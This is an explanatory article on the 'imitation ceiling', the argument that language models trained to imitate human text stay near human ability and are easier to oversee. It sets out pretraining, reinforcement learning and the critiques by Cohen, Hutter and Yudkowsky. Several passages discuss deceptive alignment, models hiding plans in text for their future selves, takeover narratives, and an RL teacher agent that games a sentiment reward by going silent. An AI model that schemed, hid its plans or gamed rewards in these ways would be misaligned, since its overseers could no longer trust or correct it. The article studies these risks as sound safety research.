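# The imitation ceiling on AI capability as a safety reassurance

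## What the imitation ceiling is and how language models learn

The imitation ceiling is the supposed upper limit, near human ability, on an AI system trained to reproduce what people write or do. It is mostly discussed in connection with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these learn first from text that people wrote. Some writers on AI safety find the idea reassuring because they expect a system that copies people to end up about as capable as people, and they think people can oversee a machine that is no cleverer than they are. They contrast such systems with ones that learn by trial and error, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

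The claim has a hard and a soft form. In the hard form, a model cannot become smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text. The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes this as a common argument and rejects it. The soft form appears in an April 2023 essay, *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work). That essay accepts that language models could in theory pass human level and claims only that their training pushes them there much less strongly than trial and error would.

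### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a whole word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, uses the phrase "The study found that" as an example. A model might assign 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of others.

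During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that actually comes next in the text. If that word was "students", to which the model gave a probability of only 3%, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that "students" would get a slightly higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, which here is about 2.5 for "participants" and about 3.5 for "students". Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each step.

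This training is imitation in the sense that a model gets the lowest average error when its probabilities match how often people continue such a passage in each possible way. It doesn't specify how the model arrives at those probabilities, as Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child is still adding, and a model may have learned arithmetic in much the same way.

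The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers use the term "policy" for the rule by which a system chooses its next move or word, expressed as a probability for each option. A Go program's policy gives a probability for each point on the board, and a language model's gives one for each token.

### From base model to assistant

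Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of mostly human-written text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than following instructions. If asked to explain photosynthesis, it may add a second question, as a school worksheet would. The term "base model" can also refer, more loosely, to a model before any given stage of reinforcement learning.

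Developers therefore go on to supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good answers, using the same next-token method. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators; newer models often learn from millions, some of them machine-generated. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, still counts this as imitation, though of a narrower group. The model now copies paid raters, most of whom are not experts, and may lose some specialist knowledge.

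The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts it so that rewarded attempts become more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method for RL from human feedback. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The algorithm then adjusts the fine-tuned model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. People now judge the model's answers, and the model no longer has to write as they would. Cunningham thinks this matters a good deal because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced.

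RL with verifiable rewards also does without the human judge. Its reward comes from a verifier, a program that automatically checks or scores an attempt, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, or the rules of a game. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes a solution, and the verifier returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the solutions that earned a 1 more probable and the others less probable. In their comparison of RL algorithms, the model made eight attempts at each problem.

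At this stage the model needs no human solution to copy, but it generates every attempt itself, so the method depends heavily on what the model learned in earlier stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls RL "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. For this reason, many developers now add a preparatory stage, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls mid-training. This stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics, science and code, and is meant to teach habits such as checking one's work and backtracking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, whose earlier training had lacked such material.

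Models can also learn from non-human sources. In distillation, developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of a slower process such as a search. Barolo recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from its flagship model to pass much of that model's reasoning skill to smaller ones. Distillation is imitation in the full sense, so any ceiling on it is the teacher's level of ability. Self-play, which needs no teacher, is reinforcement learning in which a system learns from games against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

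The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Inference-time search is the use of this extra computation to answer a question through longer reasoning, many attempts or a guided search. An argument for a ceiling therefore now needs a claim about what these later stages do, as well as about pretraining.

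### Telling a new ability from an old one

The usual claim is that post-training elicits abilities, meaning that it makes a model reliably show abilities it already had rather than giving it new ones. The word also appears in neutral descriptions of the process. For example, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers use post-training to "elicit" task-specific behaviour from the base model. Whether the word is accurate is one of the main points in dispute.

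Researchers try to settle it by counting attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so that

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.02, the model solves the problem 2% of the time on the first try, 64% of the time within 50 tries and 98% of the time within 200. If RL then raises p to 0.5, users will notice an enormous improvement on the first try. The success rate within 200 tries will barely change, because the model nearly always succeeded by then before RL too. This pattern is characteristic of elicitation, in which RL makes an existing ability more reliable. If p had been zero before RL, no number of tries would have helped, and later success would suggest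 a new ability.

p is hardly ever exactly zero, since a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The measure is therefore informative only at practical values of k, and they use values such as 128 or 1,024. They also warn that in mathematics a model can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, so they checked some of the solutions by hand. Software tests are much harder to pass by luck.

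### Four meanings of "human level"

A ceiling "near human level" could refer to any of four very different levels. The lowest is that of the typical person whose writing on a subject is in the training data. The best living expert is well above that. The human record, meaning everything people have so far found out and written down, is higher still, and no single expert knows all of it. The highest level is what humanity could find out with more time, which nobody can measure directly.

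A system can be far better than the ordinary writer and still fall short of the expert. Cunningham gives an example from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored 84%, compared with about 40% for a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In Cunningham's example, a model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. On an exam covering every field, such a model could outscore every living person even if all its answers could be found in a good library. An exam cannot show that a model knows more than people collectively do, because someone already knows the answers. This was true of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems on which systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI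 reached gold-medal scores.

Open problems test whether AI can go beyond the human record. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Within the year, AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades. Those proofs were not in the human record at the time, but mathematicians might have found them with another ten or fifty years, so the results do not settle the question raised by the fourth meaning.

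Cunningham formalizes some of these distinctions, measuring error as the squared distance from the right answer, averaged over questions. A "weakly" superhuman system has a smaller error than people have on average. A "medium" one beats the answer obtained by averaging everybody's answers, which is a harder test because individual mistakes partly cancel out. A "strong" one beats the best single person, and a "super-strong" one beats whoever is best on each question. Either the medium or the strong grade can be harder to reach, because the crowd's average is sometimes better than the best individual and sometimes worse. The super-strong grade comes closest to the human record. The fourth meaning has no counterpart here because it would need human answers that do not yet exist.

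Whether models can surpass humans also depends on the task. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports a direct comparison on the task that pretraining rewards. The models clearly did better, but this is little evidence about whether they reason better than people. On some other tasks, nobody could ever outperform humans by much. A sentence, for example, means roughly what readers take it to mean, so human judgement is the standard for interpreting it correctly.

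### The argument and where its critics leave it

With these terms in place, the reassurance runs as follows.

1. Language models learn by imitating people.
2. Imitation does not carry a system far past its source.
3. Later training only brings out what imitation taught.
4. So language models stay near human level.
5. So people can oversee them.

The first three lines are premises and the last two are conclusions. "Human level" has to mean the same thing throughout. If the source in line 2 is the whole human record, the limit in line 4 is also the whole record, and the people in line 5 would have to oversee a system that may know far more than any of them.

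Few people outright reject premise 1 as a description of pretraining, but many reject premise 2. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) rejects it by disputing the word "imitation". He argues that the training task is to predict what people write, and that predicting a text can demand more intelligence than writing it. Cunningham makes a more modest argument against the same premise, that a pure imitator can do better than each person it learned from by averaging away individual mistakes and combining the knowledge of many specialists.

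People who expect RL with a verifier to do for language models what it did for Go programs dispute premise 3. Yue and colleagues support the premise for the methods they tested in 2025, but think it might not hold for better ones.

Other critics accept the argument through line 4 but are not much reassured by it. They say that even if language models do stop near human level, developers can still build systems that learn in some other way, which line 5 would not cover. The remaining objection is that line 5 does not follow from line 4, because even systems with no more than human ability could be hard to oversee if they ran much faster than people and in very large numbers.

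## The case that imitation keeps AI near human level and makes it safer

Defenders of the ceiling argue mostly for the second premise, that imitation does not carry a system far past its source. They are responding to the argument that human ability is no natural stopping point, so an AI system that is quickly approaching human level in some field will probably go well past it. That is roughly what happened in Go.

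### Why progress might slow near human level

Defenders reply that whether the trend continues depends on where the ability comes from. A language model gets better at legal questions by imitating more closely what people who know the law would write. Once its answers match the best of theirs, closer imitation brings no further gain. Other methods of improvement may then take over, but they will probably work more slowly. Defenders therefore think it is a mistake to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range. They claim only that progress slows near peak human performance, so a model could do some superhuman things without refuting them.

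This reasoning does not apply to every ability. Training directly improves some skills, such as predicting text and finding patterns in data, without the model having to copy people who are good at them. These skills can improve past human level without slowing, and models are already better than people at next-token prediction.

The upper limit of emulation is a perfect predictor of human writing. It would assign the right probability to every continuation of every text, including what people would have written in worlds slightly different from ours or slightly ahead of it. Such a predictor would be far above human level, because it would need a rich model of every kind of author and could probably tell which untested scientific theories are plausible next steps. Defenders of the ceiling can therefore accept Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing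 it.

They place the limit lower, at the best predictor anyone could build from existing text with a network of practical size and finite computing power. This predictor learns about the world only through text, so it has little to go on where few people have written about a subject or people understand it badly. It can also do only limited calculation for each token. Suppose a document is about to state the remainder from dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one. The perfect predictor would usually get this right, because whoever wrote the document probably used a computer. The best buildable predictor would almost always get it wrong, unless it could work through the division first. Actual models are weaker still, because they learn from less text and predict even that text less well.

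Even a perfect predictor of text would be a poor guide to radically new technology, because a document that describes physics unlike anything known is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a true report, and a good predictor would continue it as such. But this argument doesn't put the limit exactly at the level of the best living expert. A predictor that can be built draws on everybody's writing, and the argument gives no way to calculate how capable that makes it.

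People who make this argument also describe ways around the limit. One is scaffolding, software that feeds prompts to a model and passes its answers to other programs or back to the model. People usually answer better when they have time to reflect, and running a model for longer costs little. If a model's quick answers are as good as a person's, its slow ones could be better, perhaps as good as those of a large group working carefully. Developers could then train the next model to emulate the slow answers and repeat the process. Another way around the limit is fine-tuning for performance, at least on tasks with a clear score and plenty of attempts to learn from. This could work for chess, but building a profitable company offers too few attempts. Even a model that never beat the best human at any task could still transform the world through speed alone.

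### What training rewards, and how much text there is

*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by considering which abilities training rewards. If no human has ever known some fact, and the fact has no bearing on how people think, learning it would not improve a model's predictions of human text, so training would not tend to teach it. The essay contrasts this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by self-play and for which human level "means absolutely nothing". According to the essay, a model that learned those games by predicting human moves would probably end up weaker.

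The argument depends heavily on the condition about human thought. People also publish tables of measurements and the output of computer programs, and a pattern that nobody has noticed in them can still help a model predict the next number. The argument therefore covers only facts that leave no trace in the text. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are not evidence against it, because the leading models no longer learn by prediction alone.

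The essay gives two further reasons for calling this path safer. First, its author thought developers might reach human level by chaining together many calls to a model about as capable as GPT-4, which would leave the reasoning in readable English. A hidden plan would have to form inside a single step, and later steps would have to pick it up from innocent-looking text. The second reason concerns agency, by which the essay means making and carrying out plans. Besides giving good answers, a model might be able to plant text that helps its future self carry out a plan no human would understand, but next-token training does not favour such a model over one that only gives good answers.

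The 2024 post *LLMs seem relatively safe* also argues that language models are "self limiting" because they need human text, which is finite. AlphaZero, by contrast, could generate new games for as long as it had electricity and chips. The post supposes, for illustration, that the leading training sets already contain 5% of the publicly available text worth using. Developers could then make them about 20 times larger, with diminishing returns as they resorted to transcripts of random videos and old mailing lists, but not 1,000 times larger, at least not soon.

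The author was sceptical of training models on text they write themselves, because human text is useful for describing the actual world, while a model's own text would repeat its blind spots and training on it would make them worse. Commenters replied that developers can reuse the same text several times, and that the shortage affects only pretraining, since models can also learn from scored attempts at tasks. The second reply has held up well, because in RL with verifiable rewards the model supplies its own attempts. Developers also now commonly use synthetic data. Anthropic, for example, lists it among the training material for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

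The finite-data argument is a better reason to expect a slowdown than a ceiling. If text runs out, progress from text stops at whatever level the text supports, but scarcity alone gives no reason to expect that level to be human. That expectation has to rest on the argument about emulation.

### What an imitator would not do

Cohen and Hutter (2025) base their argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on human conduct, pointing out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a human's, so on this argument better imitators are safer. The usual worry is that AI becomes more dangerous as it improves.

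Most of the paper responds to six arguments that an imitator could still become dangerous, typically because some part of it pursues its own goal. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, that these decisions must serve a goal, and that seizing the world's resources would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part making these decisions would have no evidence that its choices affect anything outside the computation. They argue that including such effects would make its model of its situation more complicated without explaining its experience any better, so it would have no reason to try to seize resources.

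They are less sure of their answer to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model with some other goal behaves well during training so that training will not change the goal. They argue that such a model must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the scheming part then only has to approve the result, and "a rock could do that", so further training should replace it with something more useful. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built, and networks that use the same weights for scheming and for predicting humans complicate it.

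Another of the six arguments comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model starts to treat its own output as a tale about an AI takeover and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author would not know how to take over the world, so the continuation would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works. This answer depends on the model's limited ability, and would fail for a model that could devise a better plan than any human author.

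A reader named Matthew raised the same weakness in the main argument in response to a summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected that nobody has taken total control because nobody could, so the fact that nobody has is little evidence of what people would do if they could. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but thought this was because they will probably be weak. Another reader replied that most people who came into 10 million dollars would not take great risks to turn it into 10 trillion, and that people gain power gradually. Matthew thought many would take the 10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% did.

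The world may have stayed safe because people who tried to do great harm failed, rather than because people showed restraint. This objection matters most for an imitator with powers that no person has had. In an ordinary human position, a faithful imitator copies both the failures and the restraint, so it makes little difference which one kept the world safe. Once the system can do things that nobody could do before, the historical record no longer shows what a faithful imitation would be. The argument then rests only on the observation that few people want humanity to die out, which is reassuring about extinction but much less so about tyranny.

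*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a formal version of this argument. It studies an idealised imitator that can hand a decision back to the human demonstrator when it is uncertain. These requests for help quickly become rare. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the paper puts an upper bound on its likelihood with the imitator acting instead. However, the imitator requires too much computation to build exactly, and ordinary language models do not hand decisions back in this way.

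### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Cohen and Hutter apply their conclusion only to systems trained to imitate. They explicitly exclude RL agents and similar systems that plan over the long term, because developers train these to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents and leave imitators largely alone.

A developer might still hope to get the best of both by starting with an imitator and using RL to improve it only a little. Chatbot training already includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give reasons to doubt that this preserves the imitator's safety. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, which give probabilities π(a) and β(a)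 to each action a, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / β(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions. The order of the two policies matters. Suppose people never take some action, and an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is then only about 0.01, so the imitator looks excellent. An RL policy that takes the action every time has a divergence from the imitator of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, which a developer might well allow. Its divergence from the people is infinite.

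An imitator has to leave this kind of room in new situations because it doesn't know enough to rule everything out. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever actions bring nearly the highest reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. RL can therefore adopt the reward-seeking behaviour for a one-off penalty of about Δ bits, however decent the people in the data were. More data raises the penalty by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, but it does so extraordinarily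 slowly.

The researchers then ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and an RL agent built on the same model played a teacher, rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per conversation. The agent used most of its allowed divergence early on to switch to saying nothing. Silence tended to draw an empty reply, which the sentiment program scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

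This behaviour is far from catastrophic, and the authors do not present it as a test of the whole theorem. The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can run, and the silent teacher shows only that RL can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. That still undermines the idea that a small measured drift means human-like conduct. The authors propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses allows and asks for help with the remaining probability. They know of no practical way to approximate it. They also accept that keeping a system close enough to people to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far above human level it gets.

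### The authors' own conditions and training in 2026

Current training meets most of the conditions under which these authors said their reassurance would no longer hold. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path* warned against training models to communicate well with their future selves, and called it particularly dangerous to train them on tasks that "require planning ahead and reward long-term consequences". RL with verifiable rewards comes close to the first kind of training when it scores only the final answer, because it then reinforces whatever earlier reasoning helped the model reach that answer. The second kind is now a normal way to make coding agents. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how the software company Cursor took an open base model, pretrained it further on code, and then used large-scale RL to improve it on whole tasks in a close simulation of the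 real working environment.

*LLMs seem relatively safe* argued partly from the idea that language models play human roles, which its author found less threatening than a mind built to score points. In the comments, the author granted that this argument would be weaker if outcome-based RL came to outweigh the initial training, but understood RL from human feedback to be a small layer on top. Since then, RL has become more than a small layer in at least one product. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model and used more computation for post-training than had been used to pretrain the base model.

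Composer is a specialised coding model, but the larger developers have also shifted toward RL. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased it about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI then built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training and RL alone. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now works mostly on RL.

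Imitation still matters. Rush reports that better next-token prediction before RL led to better results after it. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share of computation to use for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Most of the computation still went to pretraining, but RL's share was rising with model size, and leading models are far larger.

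The exact share of training done with RL hardly matters to Cohen and Hutter's argument, since they never claimed that it covered RL agents. The argument that imitation limits ability is harder to dismiss by pointing to RL. Even a great deal of RL might mostly elicit what the base model could already do, in which case the human data it learned from would still limit the result.

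## The case that predicting human text has no human limit

Yudkowsky rejects the idea of a human limit even for a model that learns by prediction alone. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted in April 2023, he denies that predicting all the text on the internet is a task "whose difficulty caps out as human intelligence", or at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He argues that writing a text and predicting it are different problems, and that prediction can be much harder.

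### Harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made it could pick 83 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,051. A predictor reads from left to right, so it meets 8,051 first and has to find the factors. With very large primes, a computer can do the multiplication in an instant, but factoring the product is enormously harder. Yudkowsky's argument is only about the difficulty of the task, and he doesn't expect a GPT model to manage it.

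Similarly, a researcher writing a results section only has to report what happened, but predicting that section from the methods section takes an understanding of whatever the experiment was about. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors need no theory of a new disease to record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but a model that keeps getting better at predicting the next symptom will eventually need one.

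Limited time also makes prediction harder. An author may spend days revising a passage, but the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky estimates at perhaps 200 steps for GPT-4.

In another of his examples, an actor knows you so well that she can foresee which errors you will make in conversation. When she plays you, she makes those errors without being as error-prone as you are. In all these cases, predicting a writer takes more ability than being that writer.

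Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, made a more general version of the argument. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might never exceed human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human writing, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that understood these could also guess how someone with far greater mental ability than any real person would behave. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

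The post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that some internet text is the product of nonhuman ability. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People put the games online, but a model would predict the moves better if it could play at Stockfish's level. The post suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, with humans as just the parts that touch the keyboard. It claims only that human authorship sets no limit, and leaves open whether a real network could learn to play that well.

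### The disputed step

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's task is harder than being a human, and inferred that such models would probably not think as people do. Most of the critics in the comments accept that the task has no human limit but object to that inference.

One of the critics, Jan Kulveit, replied that the brain also learns partly by predicting its next sensory input. Alexander makes the same comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Predicting sensory input perfectly is as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, a friend of Kulveit's worked on the data that revealed the Higgs boson, and a brain would need a model of particle collisions to predict what appears on that physicist's screen. If an unlimited task were enough to give a system unlimited ability, people would already have unlimited ability.

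Kulveit attributes the differences between people and models to the data they predict and the limits on their design and computing power. People try to predict lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task isn't evidence of how clever they are. A limited predictor has to use its resources where they improve its predictions most. Trying to predict a person's random slips would waste those resources, and the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the reasoning that led to it. Pressure to predict well could therefore make a model think more like a person, the opposite of what Yudkowsky inferred.

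Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without doing anything impressive.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by means of predicting them. You could ask a model directly how a news story will end, or ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways, and that copying human steps would be more useful for most economically important work. He agreed that a predictor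 near the theoretical limit would be much smarter than people and would hardly need to copy their steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any predictor got that close.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been responding to people who think a model trained on human text has no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers make this argument. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader took the claim to be that the training objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. Another said that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, but that many people get it wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. Kulveit accepted the broad claim but still objected to the comparison between the two tasks.

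Read like this, the argument defeats the hard form of the ceiling. It does much less damage to the soft form, which says only that the push past human level is weak. Training gives every token equal weight. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, "rainy" counts as much as "Kenya", as another commenter noted. If some superhuman skill raises the probability of the correct token from p to q, and matters for a fraction f of all tokens, it reduces the average error by

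f × log(q / p)

Suppose that one token in a million is a chess engine's move, and that skill at chess doubles the probability a network assigns to the correct move. Learning the skill then lowers the average error by about 0.0000007. A network of limited size may gain more by learning something else. Larger networks will have used up more of the easy gains, so rare skills become more worth learning, but we can't tell from the argument when that happens.

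Sutskever has become more guarded about what pretraining will achieve in practice. In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". But he stressed that the data is finite, doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

### Ability inside the model and ability in its output

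A model that had passed human level might not show it. The audience watching Yudkowsky's actor sees only the mistakes. Similarly, a model that could play superhuman chess should continue a beginners' game with beginners' moves, because those are the most likely. What a model does in a given setting may therefore fall short of what its weights could be used to do.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives two definitions of a model having "learned chess". Under the first, some circuit in the model's network works as a chess engine. Under the second, a short program could play well by repeatedly asking the model to continue a game labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish.

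Early language models already predicted text better than humans, though people generally considered them worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's weights beat every participant, and those who practised for hours did no better than the rest. The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it.

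*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. A good next-token predictor can still be bad at planning.

### Ways to bring hidden ability out

One proposal is to describe a better author in the prompt. Sutskever suggested asking what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that some chess records name the winner before listing the moves, so a good enough predictor that is told white wins has to find winning moves for white. A sceptic called titotal replied that the predictor would still be pattern matching on human games, a restriction that Stockfish doesn't have. A commenter on the GPT-N post imagined a prompt announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time.

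The label "Stockfish" should work well as a prompt, because real Stockfish games follow it in the training text. Prompts about an extraordinarily wise person or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis have the same problem as documents about radically new technology. A good predictor would probably continue the first with a novelist's idea of wisdom and the second with a bad proof.

Researchers can also bypass the output and read the network's internal activity. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried this with ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They define knowledge by ranking. For a question q, they pair each correct answer a with each plausible wrong answer b, and measure the share of pairs for which

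S(q, a) > S(q, b)

where S is a method of scoring answers. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The internal method was a simple classifier that read the network's activity, trained on about 2,000 other questions with known answers. Across three open models, it found 40% more knowledge on average than the external methods did, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

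The model would fail a pass@1,000 test on those questions, so even a large number of attempts can miss something the network holds. However, Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the missing answers before the classifier could recognise them, and people already knew all these facts. Questions that nobody can answer would have no labelled examples, so a classifier would have to be trained on easier questions, and the skill might not carry over.

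Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without human labels. Their algorithm has a pretrained model label a set of examples, then searches for labels that fit together well. It gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. In one test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached 80% accuracy, about the same as with the true labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. Neither prompting with the annotators' labels nor the usual commercial chat training brought out the full ability.

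The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule had nothing to do with the model's own concept of a good poem. It may also fail on a superhuman skill that matches no concept people could name in the instructions.

Reinforcement learning might also bring hidden ability out, by rewarding good answers regardless of who would have written them.

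### What would show that it is there

A convincing test needs questions that experts usually get wrong and whose answers were not in the training text. It must also elicit the answers with a method that could not itself have taught the model the skill, such as a prompt or a comparison of probabilities.

On two of Yudkowsky's own examples, news and the results of experiments, AI systems asked for answers have so far performed at roughly human level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also found the AI systems about level with people with outstanding forecasting records, rather than clearly ahead (*AI models have likely reached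 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and human experts predict the results of experiments, using 405 tasks based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

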